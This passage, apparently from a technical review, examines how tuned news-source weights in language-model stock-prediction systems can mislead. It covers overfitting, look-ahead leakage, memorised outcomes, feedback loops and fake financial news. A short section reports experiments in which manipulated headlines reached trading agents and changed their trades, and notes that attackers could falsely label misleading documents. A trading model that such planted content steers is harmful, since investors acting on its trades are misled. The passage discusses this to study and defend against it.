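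Subtracting the market's return doesn't remove this effect. The residual return that Zhao and Welsch use also subtracts each stock's average drift over the past year, which would remove a steady sector trend once it had lasted long enough. A new trend would still affect the reward. Chaithra and colleagues suggest that their learned weights reflect patterns such as writing style and the details of a topic, so an outlet's weight may partly reflect what it covers.

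Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and found that the agents' choices did no better than these replacements. A builder could adapt this test to source weights by keeping the model's answer but checking it against the return of another company in the same sector. If an outlet's advantage remains, its articles are informative about the sector, or simply favour it, and contain little information about the company.

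#### Testing the tuned weights

The builder can test all three effects together by swapping documents. This means running the system with equal weights and with tuned weights, then repeating both runs after replacing each document with one from the same outlet and period about a different company. The replacements should carry the original company's name so that the model doesn't treat them as irrelevant.

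If tuned weights beat equal weights only with the correct documents, the gain probably comes from what the outlets report about each company. If tuned weights still do better after the documents are swapped, the gain comes from something the outlet's articles share, such as their tone, their tendency to produce "neutral" answers or their coverage of a sector. The swap needs extra model calls but no new market data, so a builder can run it on the past headlines used to evaluate the weights.

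## Chance correlations, leakage and changing markets

An outlet can have an excellent record on past headlines but be no help on new ones. It may have been lucky, the system may have used information from after the prediction date, or the market may have changed. More data makes a lucky record less likely but doesn't fix leakage, and older data may reflect market conditions that have since changed.

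### How many predictions it takes to tell two outlets apart

Suppose the model is right 55% of the time with one outlet's documents and 53% of the time with another's. To detect the difference, a builder needs this many independent predictions for each outlet:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 9,700 predictions per outlet, or about 39,000 for a gap of one point. If each of the 20,000 headlines that Zhao and Welsch used for tuning in 2024 had drawn on just one of the eight outlets, each outlet would have had 2,500 predictions, enough to detect a gap of about four points.

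A paired test, which runs every headline with each outlet's documents in turn, needs far fewer headlines. If exactly one of the two answers is right for 10% of headlines, about 2,000 headlines are enough to detect a two-point gap in accuracy.

Both calculations assume independent predictions, but headlines about the same stock on the same day share one return. If ten headlines about Apple appear on a day when its shares jump, and the model answers "positive" to all of them, the builder has seen one success, not ten. The usual correction is

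effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of predictions in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. The denominator is the design effect. The 2026 test by Zhao and Welsch had 2.08 news items for each combination of stock and day. If the answers within a combination were always right or wrong together, its 112,640 items would be worth 54,120 independent ones.

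Grouping by day can matter more. The test had about 150 items a day, so a correlation of only 0.02 between items from the same day would give a design effect of 4.0 and an effective sample of about 28,400.

Uneven group sizes make the problem worse. Suppose nine stock-days have one headline each and a tenth has eleven. The average group size is two, but m should be the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of headlines, which is 130 / 20 = 6.5. If results within a group always agree, the 20 headlines carry about as much information as three independent ones.

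A builder who doesn't know ρ can resample whole trading days and recalculate the gap between outlets each time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) accounts for shared dates differently when it tests whether a system's sell decisions pick stocks that later fall. It replaces each stock sold with a random one from the same date, repeats this 5,000 times and compares the share of falls among the random choices with the share among the real ones. A market-wide drop then raises both shares alike.

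### The cost of searching

Choosing the best of many outlets, return windows or neutral bands favours lucky ones. Eight outlets, three windows and five bands give 120 combinations. If none has a real advantage and the tests are independent, six will pass at the 5% level on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.8%.

Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu proposed a measure of this danger, called the probability of backtest overfitting. The builder cuts the history into equal blocks, picks the best option using half of them and checks its rank in the other half, then repeats this for every possible split of the blocks. The probability is the share of splits in which the chosen option ranks below the median in the other half. The table gives an invented example that shows the accuracy of three sets of source weights in four quarters.

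| Weights | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| B | 50% | 57% | 49% | 50% |
| C | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

There are six ways to choose two of the four quarters for tuning. If they are Q1 and Q2, or Q1 and Q3, set A wins with 55% but comes last in the other two quarters with 48.5%. In the other four splits, C wins and then comes first or second. The winner therefore comes last in two of the six splits, which makes the probability of overfitting 33%. A random choice among three sets would also come last a third of the time, so by this measure the tuning did no better than chance. With many options, a random choice falls below the median about half the time. Dividing real data into 16 blocks gives 12,870 ways to choose half of them for tuning.

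For trading results, Bailey and López de Prado introduced the deflated Sharpe ratio. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes it as a correction for the number of trials and for the shape of the return distribution. The first step is to calculate the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

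Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The second step compares the observed ratio, SR, with this bar:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²))

where T is the number of days and both Sharpe ratios are daily. A common requirement is a result above 0.95.

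Suppose a builder tries 20 sets of source weights over one year, and the best portfolio has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 2.36, the same as the PPO portfolio in 2021. With one year of data, σ is about 1 on an annual scale, so the best of 20 worthless portfolios would reach about 1.9 by chance. If returns are normal, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.67, compared with 0.99 if the builder had tried only one set.

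The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but sets of source weights rarely are. If the returns of the 20 portfolios have a correlation of 0.9, their Sharpe ratios differ much less by chance. The bar then falls to 0.6, and the same portfolio scores 0.96. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) accounts for this correlation by estimating σ from the actual spread among trials, and it counts the trials from an automatic record of every strategy the search tested. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had to use a theoretical σ because most of its trials produced other kinds of score. With 545 trials and 139 test days, its bar was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, and no portfolio in the study came close.

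Few researchers make such a correction. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which had a trading test. Only seven of these adjusted a result for the number of trials. Another 23 reported a count, but 13 of them counted random seeds for one configuration, which reflects the randomness of training rather than how many configurations were tried. The papers came from one curated collection, and language models classified them, though a program checked every supporting quotation against the text.

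### Articles from after the prediction

Look-ahead leakage is the use of information that was not available when the system was supposed to make its prediction. Chaithra and colleagues retrieve context for each Indian test headline from "a 3-day window centered around the test date". Taken literally, that window runs from the day before the headline to the day after.

The label for a Monday headline is set by the return from Monday's opening price to Tuesday's. An article published on Tuesday morning could report that the shares had opened 4% higher, which is the answer to the test question. Articles from later on Monday could reveal part of that answer.

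This would also distort the source weights. An outlet that publishes a daily summary of price moves would look very accurate, while one that reported the original news would gain nothing from the window. If the leak exists, it wasn't enough to make any version as accurate as always answering "neutral". The builder can test for it by rerunning the system using only documents published before the headline and checking which outlets lose their advantage.

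Zhao and Welsch controlled for this much more carefully in 2026. They timestamp company filings by when the SEC's system accepted them, because a filing date doesn't show whether a document arrived before or after the market closed. They remove later documents before calculating any relevance scores, because the program rescales the scores within each pool of candidates, and a future article could change the ranking of the others even if the program discarded it afterwards. They remove the triggering headline and its duplicates from the pool, and limit the prices in the prompt to those already known. Their audit found no future documents among the selected evidence.

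### Outcomes the model already contains

Timestamps control what goes into the prompt, but a language model may also have learned about later events during training. Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, according to Meta's model card. The data may therefore cover all of Zhao and Welsch's 2021 trading test and the first nine months of their 2022 test.

The same is true of their 2026 study, which tests Llama 3.1 on the years 2021 to 2023, although the model's pretraining data runs to December 2023. The prompt includes the stock's ticker and the prediction date, the information needed to retrieve a memorised outcome. Of the three source-weighting studies, only the Indian one tested its model, Llama 3.2, entirely on headlines from after the model's data cutoff.

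#### Testing for memory

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* measures this kind of memory by giving Llama 3.3 a company's name, its ticker and a date, with no news. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown" for the share price movement that day. The combined probability of "up" and "down" is the measure of recall. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

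Average recall was substantial throughout the training years and fell to almost zero right after the December 2023 cutoff. In a regression, the model's reading of a headline predicted returns better when recall was high. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall added 0.067 percentage points to the reading's effect on the next day's return, about a third of the usual effect.

The link disappeared in 2024. That fits the memory explanation, but recall was so close to zero that year that it varied little, which limits what the regression can show. Companies with high recall also tend to be heavily covered, and news about them might be more informative for reasons other than memory.

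To check tuned source weights, a builder could run the recall query on every stock-day in the test. If the tuned weights beat equal weights only where recall is high, the tuning has probably favoured documents that help the model recall the outcome. The random-label control doesn't rule this out, because favouring such documents would raise the reward only when the returns are real.

#### What happens after the cutoff

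*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents based on GPT-4o over half a year in 2021 and half a year in 2024, before and after the model's October 2023 cutoff. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, and the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second. However, a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the periods may have differed in ways that the market's total return doesn't show. When the researchers altered the news, prices and other inputs, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same, which is more direct evidence that the agents relied on something other than those inputs.

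Training a model only on text from before the test period gives a cleaner comparison. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares such models with versions that had also seen later text. Without the later text, the Sharpe ratio was 12% lower for one model (3.20 against 3.65), 4% lower for another (3.37 against 3.52) and 41% lower for a third (0.86 against 1.46), while a fourth showed no such pattern. The first two differences are far smaller than the drop in *Profit Mirage*. Small models trained from scratch probably also memorise less than GPT-4o.

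In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 9,000 questions about events from January 2023 to September 2026 to measure when models' financial knowledge ends. OpenAI gives February 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy didn't fall to its lower level until June. For two Claude models, the measured month matched the developer's date. *FinCosmos* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's knowledge can also end months before the reported date. A builder should therefore leave several months between the stated cutoff and the start of the test.

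*FinCutBench* asked four models to rank 30 US stocks and funds each month and compared them with an older model on the same months. After the newer models' knowledge cutoffs, their rank correlation with returns fell by 0.33 relative to the older model's, a statistically significant drop. In China it fell by 0.05, which was not significant.

The US result is weaker evidence of memory than it looks. Before the boundary, the newer models beat the older one by only 0.05 on average, and afterwards they trailed it by 0.28. Losing an advantage from memory should only have brought them level with the older model. Three of the four models had three months of results after the boundary, so an unusual summer could explain much of the fall.

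A model can also remember an outcome without using it in a forecast, so recall alone doesn't prove that a backtest is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recalled 87% of companies' earnings-per-share figures published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of those published afterwards. When the team instead gave it older financial data and asked it to forecast the same earnings, the change in its error was no worse than the older model's.

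#### Removing memory or testing later

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to subtract the memory while the model writes its answer. They run the model on two prompts, one with the financial data and one that only asks it to recall the outcome, and combine the scores of each possible next word:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

The strength α rises when the model is unusually confident about a stock on a particular date. On five large US companies, the method cut one model's average return for 2010 to 2020 by 67%. For the three larger models, the average Sharpe ratio for 2025 changed by at most 0.10. Because the method mostly affects old data, it is probably removing memory, but it may also remove some legitimate reasoning. The method needs access to the model's word scores, which users of open models such as Llama have.

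The simplest remedy is to test only on events after the cutoff. This leaves a short test period, so a builder should judge the results by accuracy over thousands of headlines, not by the Sharpe ratio.

Most researchers split their data by date but do not control for what the model may have memorized in training. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems, of which 50 reported splitting their data by time. In Zhang's audit, 51 papers had a test period that might overlap the model's training data, and 50 of them did nothing to control for it.

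### When a signal stops working

A real relationship can also weaken or reverse. In a November 2026 study, MohammadpourAzari and colleagues developed a stock-ranking signal on 24 companies, mostly in energy, materials, mining and utilities. The signal came from a regression on 40 price and accounting measures, not from news. Before looking at returns for 82 other companies, they committed to testing a rule that bet against the signal.

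The table shows the results from 2017 to 2025, after trading costs. The "core" mixes the fallback portfolio with an equal investment in every stock, and the last two rows add a small bet based on the signal.

| Portfolio | Annual return | Yearly growth relative to equal investment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal investment | 14.38% | 0 |
| Core without the signal | 14.06% | −0.27 points |
| Betting against the signal | 13.88% | −0.43 points |
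| Following the signal | 14.04% | −0.30 points |

The 95% interval for the rule fixed in advance runs from −1.33 to +0.44 points, so the test doesn't show that the rule was harmful, but it doesn't support using it either. Much of the shortfall came from the core. Relative to the core, betting against the signal reduced returns by 0.16 points a year and following it reduced them by 0.02, so the signal was nearly worthless either way.

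The two groups of companies cover the same years, so this tested whether the signal carried over to other stocks, not to a later market. Following the signal made money in some periods and then lost it again, which is evidence of change over time. Anyone building source weights should test the two kinds of transfer separately, by learning the weights on one group of stocks and scoring them on other stocks in the same years, then on the same stocks in later years.

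#### The safeguards

After the failed test, the researchers built a controller that limits the damage from a bad signal. It uses the learning rule described earlier to divide probability among following the signal, betting against it and holding a fallback portfolio. The fallback is fully invested in stocks, ignores the signal and trades little.

An evidence gate then checks the last 50 completed results for each direction, measured as gains over the fallback. It allows a direction only if

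average gain − 1.645 × standard error > 0

and otherwise moves that probability to the fallback. This looks like a 5% test, but each result covers five days and a new one starts every day, so neighbouring results share most of their returns. If daily returns are independent, the true standard error is about 2.2 times the calculated one, and a worthless signal would pass about 23% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the 5% level is only nominal.

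Next, a loss budget sets aside enough to cover the worst allowed loss on every open bet. If the gate approves a probability of 0.6 but the free budget covers only 0.4, the controller reduces the bet to 0.4. When the bet closes, its reserve returns to the budget, plus any gain or minus any loss. This stops several reasonable-looking bets from adding up to a dangerous one before their results are known.

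Finally, 80% of the starting capital always stays in the fallback strategy, so the controller can never leave the investor with less than 80% of what the fallback alone would have produced. In the historical test, the largest shortfall was 0.159%.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee allows a shortfall of 20%. The figure of 15.9 basis points comes from one historical run, with a controller designed after the researchers had seen how the signal performed on these stocks. That figure is also relative to the fallback, which at one point fell 37% from its peak when run as a single portfolio.

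The shortfall was small largely because the bets were tiny. The controller could use 20% of the capital, and it gave the signal an average probability of 10.8%. Each bet moved at most 5% of a portfolio from some stocks to others. On average, only about 0.1% of total capital was invested differently from the fallback. Even a version that always bet against the signal, with the same 80% protected, fell at most 57 basis points behind.

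The gate didn't reduce the loss in this run. Removing both the gate and the budget raised the largest shortfall to 26.8 basis points, but with the budget alone it was 10.6, smaller than with the full controller. The gate did stop the system from betting on 62% of decisions. In simulations with no real signal, the controller placed no bet 98% of the time, and it made money when the researchers planted a signal that changed direction. No real signal in the study was good enough to show that the controller could do the same in a market.

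#### Applying the idea to source weights

Equal weights are the natural fallback for tuned source weights. The builder would run both on every headline and use the tuned weights only while their recent results were clearly better. The builder could also limit how many extra errors the tuned weights may make before the system returns to equal weights.

The gate would need far more than 50 results. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 10% of headlines, a real two-point advantage would pass a gate based on 50 independent headlines only about 12% of the time. Detecting it reliably takes the 2,000 headlines calculated earlier, or 100 trading days at 20 independent headlines a day. If outlets' advantages usually disappear sooner, the system can't learn them in time to use them.

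## Weights that reinforce themselves and sources that move prices

Source weights help determine which articles the model reads, and only the outlets that published those articles can gain or lose weight from its answer. An outlet with an early advantage can therefore gain more weight even if its articles are no better than those of other outlets. The market can create a similar loop, because an article can move the same share price that is later used to judge whether the article was useful.

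### How frequent use raises a weight

Under the direct rule, the expected change in an outlet's weight depends on both its accuracy and how often the program uses it, as the earlier formula shows. Suppose two outlets are equally accurate, but the program uses one 3,000 times and the other 1,000 times. The table shows the expected changes in their weights before renormalisation, for an easier task and a harder one.

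| Accuracy with either outlet | 3,000 uses | 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| 45% | −0.030 | −0.010 |

At 61% accuracy, the rule gives more weight to outlets that are used more often, even if they are no better. If all eight outlets started at a weight of 0.125 and the program used only these two, their weights would end at about 0.176 and 0.135 after renormalisation. An article from the first outlet that matched four of a headline's five keywords would then outrank an article from the second that matched all five.

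Below 50% accuracy, the effect reverses. The more often the program uses an outlet, the more weight that outlet loses, and the outlets that the program never uses end up with the highest weights.

The weights also affect how often the program uses each outlet. Suppose the two outlets often tie on keyword overlap and the prompt has room for only one article. If accuracy is above 50%, the lead may change a few times, but eventually one outlet gets far enough ahead to win every tie, and the other stops gaining weight. If accuracy is below 50%, each time an outlet loses weight, the other wins the next tie, so their weights stay close. Two identical outlets can therefore end up with very different or nearly equal weights, depending only on how hard the task is.

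To detect this, a builder can compare each outlet's change in weight with how often it was used, then repeat the tuning with the headlines in a different order. If a different outlet ranks first each time, the ranking was decided by early luck.

### Outlets that reach zero

In the Indian study by Chaithra and colleagues, PPO reduced the weights of Business Standard and NDTV Profit to zero. The direct rule could hardly have done the same. Ignoring renormalisation, erasing Business Standard's starting weight of 0.1523 would take about 1,500 more wrong answers than right ones. Even if the outlet had appeared in the prompt for all 6,134 test headlines, the model would have had to be wrong on about 62% of them, whereas it was right on about 60% by the test labels.

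During training, PPO can raise an outlet's weight from zero because it replaces all the weights at each step. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, an excluded outlet stays excluded, because retrieval skips it and it can't receive further credit. Even if Business Standard's coverage improved the following year, market feedback would never raise its weight.

### Early luck in source memory

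Zhao and Welsch's source memory records a success ratio instead of a running total, which almost removes the counting effect. Ignoring class weights, an outlet type with 61% accuracy has a utility of 0.610 after 1,000 or 3,000 results. Because of shrinkage, the larger record still raises the ranking score slightly more, by 0.033 compared with 0.032.

The ratio doesn't correct for early exposure. Suppose news and filings both lead to correct answers 61% of the time, but seven of the first ten answers from news are correct and only three of the first ten from filings. Three or fewer correct answers out of ten would happen by chance about one time in twenty. If both records are the same in all three return windows, news gains 0.0125 and filings lose 0.0125. A news article with a relevance of 0.70 then outranks a filing with 0.72.

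From then on, the program selects news more often, so new results tend to soon correct the overly good record that news got by luck. It selects filings less often, so a poor record caused by bad luck can last longer, because the program collects less of the evidence that would correct it.

Zhao and Welsch call this a "policy-dependent feedback loop" and limit the size of each adjustment to control it. The adjustments in this example are too small to reach that limit, and the shrinkage and the multiplier of 0.30 do more to keep the loop weak. They also cite their shuffled-feedback test as a mitigation, but that test can only help detect a problem, not reduce it. Zhao and Welsch acknowledge that their measures don't fully remove self-reinforcement.

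### Giving neglected sources a chance

A minimum weight keeps an outlet from being permanently excluded, but it may not bring the outlet back into the prompt. At a weight of 0.01, an article with perfect keyword overlap scores only 0.01, while an article that shares one of five keywords with the headline scores 0.03 if its outlet has a weight of 0.15.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) ran into the same problem with health documents in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source, with a minimum weight of 0.10. In a test of weight updates over ten queries, four of the eight source types never reached the top five results, so their weights did not change.

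Exploration means occasionally choosing a source at random, regardless of its weight. If a program did this on 5% of 20,000 headlines, each of eight outlets would get about 125 random trials. If those random choices were two percentage points less accurate, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points. But with 125 trials, the standard error of an outlet's measured accuracy is 4.5 points, which is small enough to identify a very good outlet but too large to rank similar ones.

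Limiting the adjustments, as source memory does, lets the system still select neglected sources but doesn't correct a mistaken record. It also limits how much the system can benefit from a correct one.

A better option for a builder with an archive is to rerun past headlines using only the neglected outlet's articles. This provides the missing evidence without affecting live predictions. It works only if the system keeps collecting articles from outlets it no longer uses and if its own trades didn't influence the returns.

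### News that moves prices without adding information

On a Sunday in May 1998, The New York Times published an article about two experimental cancer drugs from EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. EntreMed's shares, which had closed at about $12 on Friday, opened at $85 on Monday and closed at $51.81. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, the company's finance chief attributed the jump to publicity, not new findings. When Nature published results the previous November, the shares had risen 28% to $15.25.

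The effect on the newspaper's weight would depend on when the return period started. The shares rose by more than 300% from Friday's close to Monday's close, so "positive" would be correct and the newspaper would gain weight. But they fell 39% from Monday's open to Monday's close. The 2024 loop used open-to-open returns, so unless the shares recovered overnight, it would score the same answer as wrong and reduce the newspaper's weight.

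The shares closed above $30 in the following three weeks, so much of the rise lasted. A builder who wants forecasts could reasonably value an outlet with that much influence. But the price rise was not evidence that the article contained new information, or that the drugs would work in people.

EntreMed was an extreme case, but old news also moves prices more generally. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured how stale a story was by its similarity to the previous ten stories about the same company. Stock returns responded less to stale news, but the return on the day of a stale story tended to reverse over the following week. The reversal was larger in stocks with more trading by individual investors, who traded more aggressively on stale news. A same-day reward could therefore credit an outlet for a price move that would largely disappear within days.

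Fedyk and Hodson (2023), in *When can the market identify old news?*, found in an experiment that even finance professionals struggled to recognise old information when it was recombined from several sources. In 17 million articles from the Bloomberg terminal, prices moved more, and later reversed more, after such recombinations than after direct reprints.

A retrieval system similarly recombines old news whenever it puts articles from several outlets into one prompt. The model might then treat five accounts of one old fact as five separate pieces of evidence. Fedyk and Hodson studied people and markets, so whether language models do this still needs testing. Removing near-duplicates would help with reprints, but not with articles that rearrange old facts in new words.

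The length of the return window can also determine whether a source is rewarded for stale news. In *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market* (Birz, 2017), stale newspaper stories about unemployment predicted the S&P 500's return over the next week, and the effect reversed completely the week after. A reward based on five-day returns could credit the newspapers for this, while one based on ten-day returns would give them no credit on average. Subtracting the market's return would also remove most of this effect, because the whole index moved, but it wouldn't help with stale news about one company.

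A builder can apply Tetlock's measure to the retrieved articles and calculate each outlet's accuracy separately for fresh and stale stories. An outlet that is accurate only on stale stories over short windows is probably benefiting from temporary price moves.

### Promotional and false articles

Some articles move prices by design. The SEC brought civil fraud charges against 27 companies and individuals over stock promotion on popular investing sites. Kiplinger's *Beware Fake Stock News* reported that the SEC alleged more than 250 of the articles falsely stated that the companies had not paid the writers. One of the sites was Seeking Alpha, which is among the eight sources in Zhao and Welsch's 2024 system.

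In *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023), Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner studied articles from an undercover SEC investigation and found that fraudulent news raised both retail trading and prices. An earlier version, *Fake News*, reported a temporary price effect for small companies and none for large ones. The Indian study used NIFTY 50 companies, and Zhao and Welsch's 2026 study used 89 mostly Nasdaq-listed stocks, so this kind of manipulation probably matters less in those studies than it would in a system covering small companies.

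A study quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018) found no statistically significant difference between how prices reacted to fake articles and to a matched control sample. Advisor Perspectives took this to mean that the market had discounted the fake news. But if prices also reacted to the control articles, the result could instead mean that investors treated both kinds alike.

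False reports can also move the share prices of large companies, at least briefly. On the morning of 7 April 2025, a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs sent the S&P 500 up more than 7%. The index lost nearly all of that gain once the White House denied the report (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*). A reward measured over minutes would have credited the outlets that repeated the claim, while one based on daily returns would have missed most of the spike.

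The episode also shows how prices and news can drive each other. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) reports that accounts on X had exaggerated an official's noncommittal answer. Poynter quoted CNBC's explanation that it had aired the unconfirmed claim while "chasing the news of the market moves". Reuters then published a story based on CNBC's headline and later withdrew it.

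*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* analysed Seeking Alpha articles and found that fake stories attracted more attention than legitimate ones. Commenters showed no sign of being able to detect the fakes, and the site's editors had only a modest ability to do so, but machine learning algorithms could identify them. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reported that fake articles tend to target companies with complex financial statements and to cluster in the days before earnings releases. A builder could therefore check whether an outlet gets most of its credit from small, hard-to-analyse companies just before they report earnings.

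Manipulated news can also mislead trading models directly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews one experiment in which headlines altered on a single day lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. In another, 69% of false items reached the trading agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. Neither result measures the effect on source weights, which could add to the damage. If a false article moves the price in the expected direction, its outlet gains weight, and that outlet's articles about every other company then rank higher.

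Builders can reduce this risk by limiting how much credit an outlet can earn from any one stock or day, and by excluding thinly traded stocks from the feedback. They should also record which articles contributed to each change in weight, so that if an outlet withdraws a story, as Reuters did, they can reverse the credit the outlet earned from it.

### When the system's own trades affect its reward

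*Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions "performative" if they change the outcome they are meant to predict, and gives stock price prediction as one example. Suppose a system answers "positive" and its owner buys the stock. The purchase pushes up the price, which makes the answer more likely to be correct and raises the weights of the outlets in the prompt.

Price impact tends to grow with the square root of the order size. A common rule of thumb is

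price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume would raise the price by about 0.2%, close to the largest next-day news effect mentioned earlier. Buying 0.01% of the volume would raise the price by 0.02%, nearly as much as typical news, if the rule holds for such small orders. The reward includes these effects only if the return period starts before the purchase affects the price and ends before the impact fades.

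An order for 1% of a day's trading is $5 million in a stock that trades $500 million a day, but only $10,000 in one that trades $1 million. A small investor could therefore ignore the problem for large companies, but not necessarily for very small ones.

Past data can't show how strong this feedback will be. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, demonstrates this with a simple model:

next return = forecastable part + β × own trade + noise

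If the system wasn't trading when the data were collected, its own trade was always zero, so every value of β fits the data equally well. Schmitt also proves that the gap between historical and live error is small if the trades barely affect the market.

Feedback can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. In a second model, Schmitt assumes that trades push returns against the forecast, as can happen when many investors follow the same signal. A forecaster that uses a share c of the signal then has an expected squared error of

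(c × (1 + f) − 1)² + unavoidable noise

where f is the strength of the feedback. Without feedback, using the full signal adds no error, while using a quarter of it adds 0.56. When f is 1, the full signal adds an error of 1.00 and the quarter only 0.25. By the same logic, an outlet that earned a high weight on historical returns could become a poor source once many systems trade on its articles.

In *Performative Market Making*, Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025) model feedback in the opposite direction, where prices move towards the values implied by widely used models. They assume this pull instead of estimating it from market data, and support their results with proofs and simulations. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) describes hedge funds that move prices in a highly correlated way by acting on their price predictions, but only as a motivating example.

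Schmitt cites some evidence of crowding in real markets. Published trading signals became weaker once investors knew about them, and in August 2007 many funds with similar strategies lost money at the same time. For source weights, the effect remains a theoretical concern. The three source-weighting studies used historical data and placed no real orders, so their trades could not have affected their rewards.

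Schmitt proves that randomising trades makes short-term feedback measurable under a linear model. A builder could randomly skip half of the trades the system recommends, then compare returns after the executed and skipped trades. Detecting an impact of 0.2% in a stock with a daily volatility of 2% would take about 1,600 independent trades of each kind, and detecting 0.02% would take about 160,000. A simpler precaution is to update the source weights only from the skipped trades, because the system's own orders can't have moved those returns.

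### Estimating reliability without returns

In Zhao and Welsch's 2026 system, "trust" means a source's past usefulness, not its truthfulness, so a builder who wants to know which outlets report accurately needs another measure. Some methods do not use stock returns.

One is to compare what the sources say. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system called RA-RAG that turns documents into factual questions and answers each question separately from every source. It replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know". The remaining answers are then put to a vote in which every source initially counts equally. A source's reliability is

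reliability = answers that match the winning answer / answers other than "I don't know"

The program then gives each source a voting weight of N × reliability − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, and a reliability of 0.1 gives −0.1.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mainly on simulated sources with known error rates, where it consistently beat methods that ignore reliability. It normally consults only the four most reliable sources that have relevant documents. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.768. Choosing the four most reliable sources without checking relevance reduced accuracy to 0.689.

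They also estimated the reliability of three real sources and compared the results with fact-checkers' verdicts:

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| Account posting breaking news | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The method ranked the three correctly but underestimated the last two by seven or eight percentage points. It judged 95% of Politician A's claims correctly but only 80% of the breaking-news account's, because recent claims had fewer sources to check them against. This is a serious weakness for stock news, which may be most valuable before other outlets have confirmed it.

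Cross-checking also fails when sources repeat the same error. In the case of the false tariff report, CNBC and Reuters would have looked like two confirmations, although Reuters took its story from CNBC. A builder could group stories with a common origin and count each group once. Hwang and colleagues list other limits, including specialised topics with few references and reliable sources that suddenly spread false information, for example after an account is hacked.

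Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon instead set the weights by hand, giving peer-reviewed research 0.95, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. They tested these weights with ten queries on 120 health documents, ten of which contained deliberately misleading medical claims.

The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, while the share of misleading ones fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 results to 14 across all ten queries. Four queries improved, four stayed the same and two got worse. The misleading documents carried accurate labels such as "AI-generated", and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon note that an attacker could give them false ones.

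Fixed weights avoid both feedback loops because neither past use nor returns can change them. But they also can't adjust when an outlet improves or declines, and the two researchers had no independent measure of credibility to check the weights against.

Neither method shows whether an article will help predict a stock's return. A builder who cares about both accuracy and prediction should therefore store separate scores for each outlet's reliability and past usefulness, using the first to decide which articles may enter the prompt and the second to rank those that qualify. A false story that moved the market could then raise its outlet's usefulness score without raising its reliability score.
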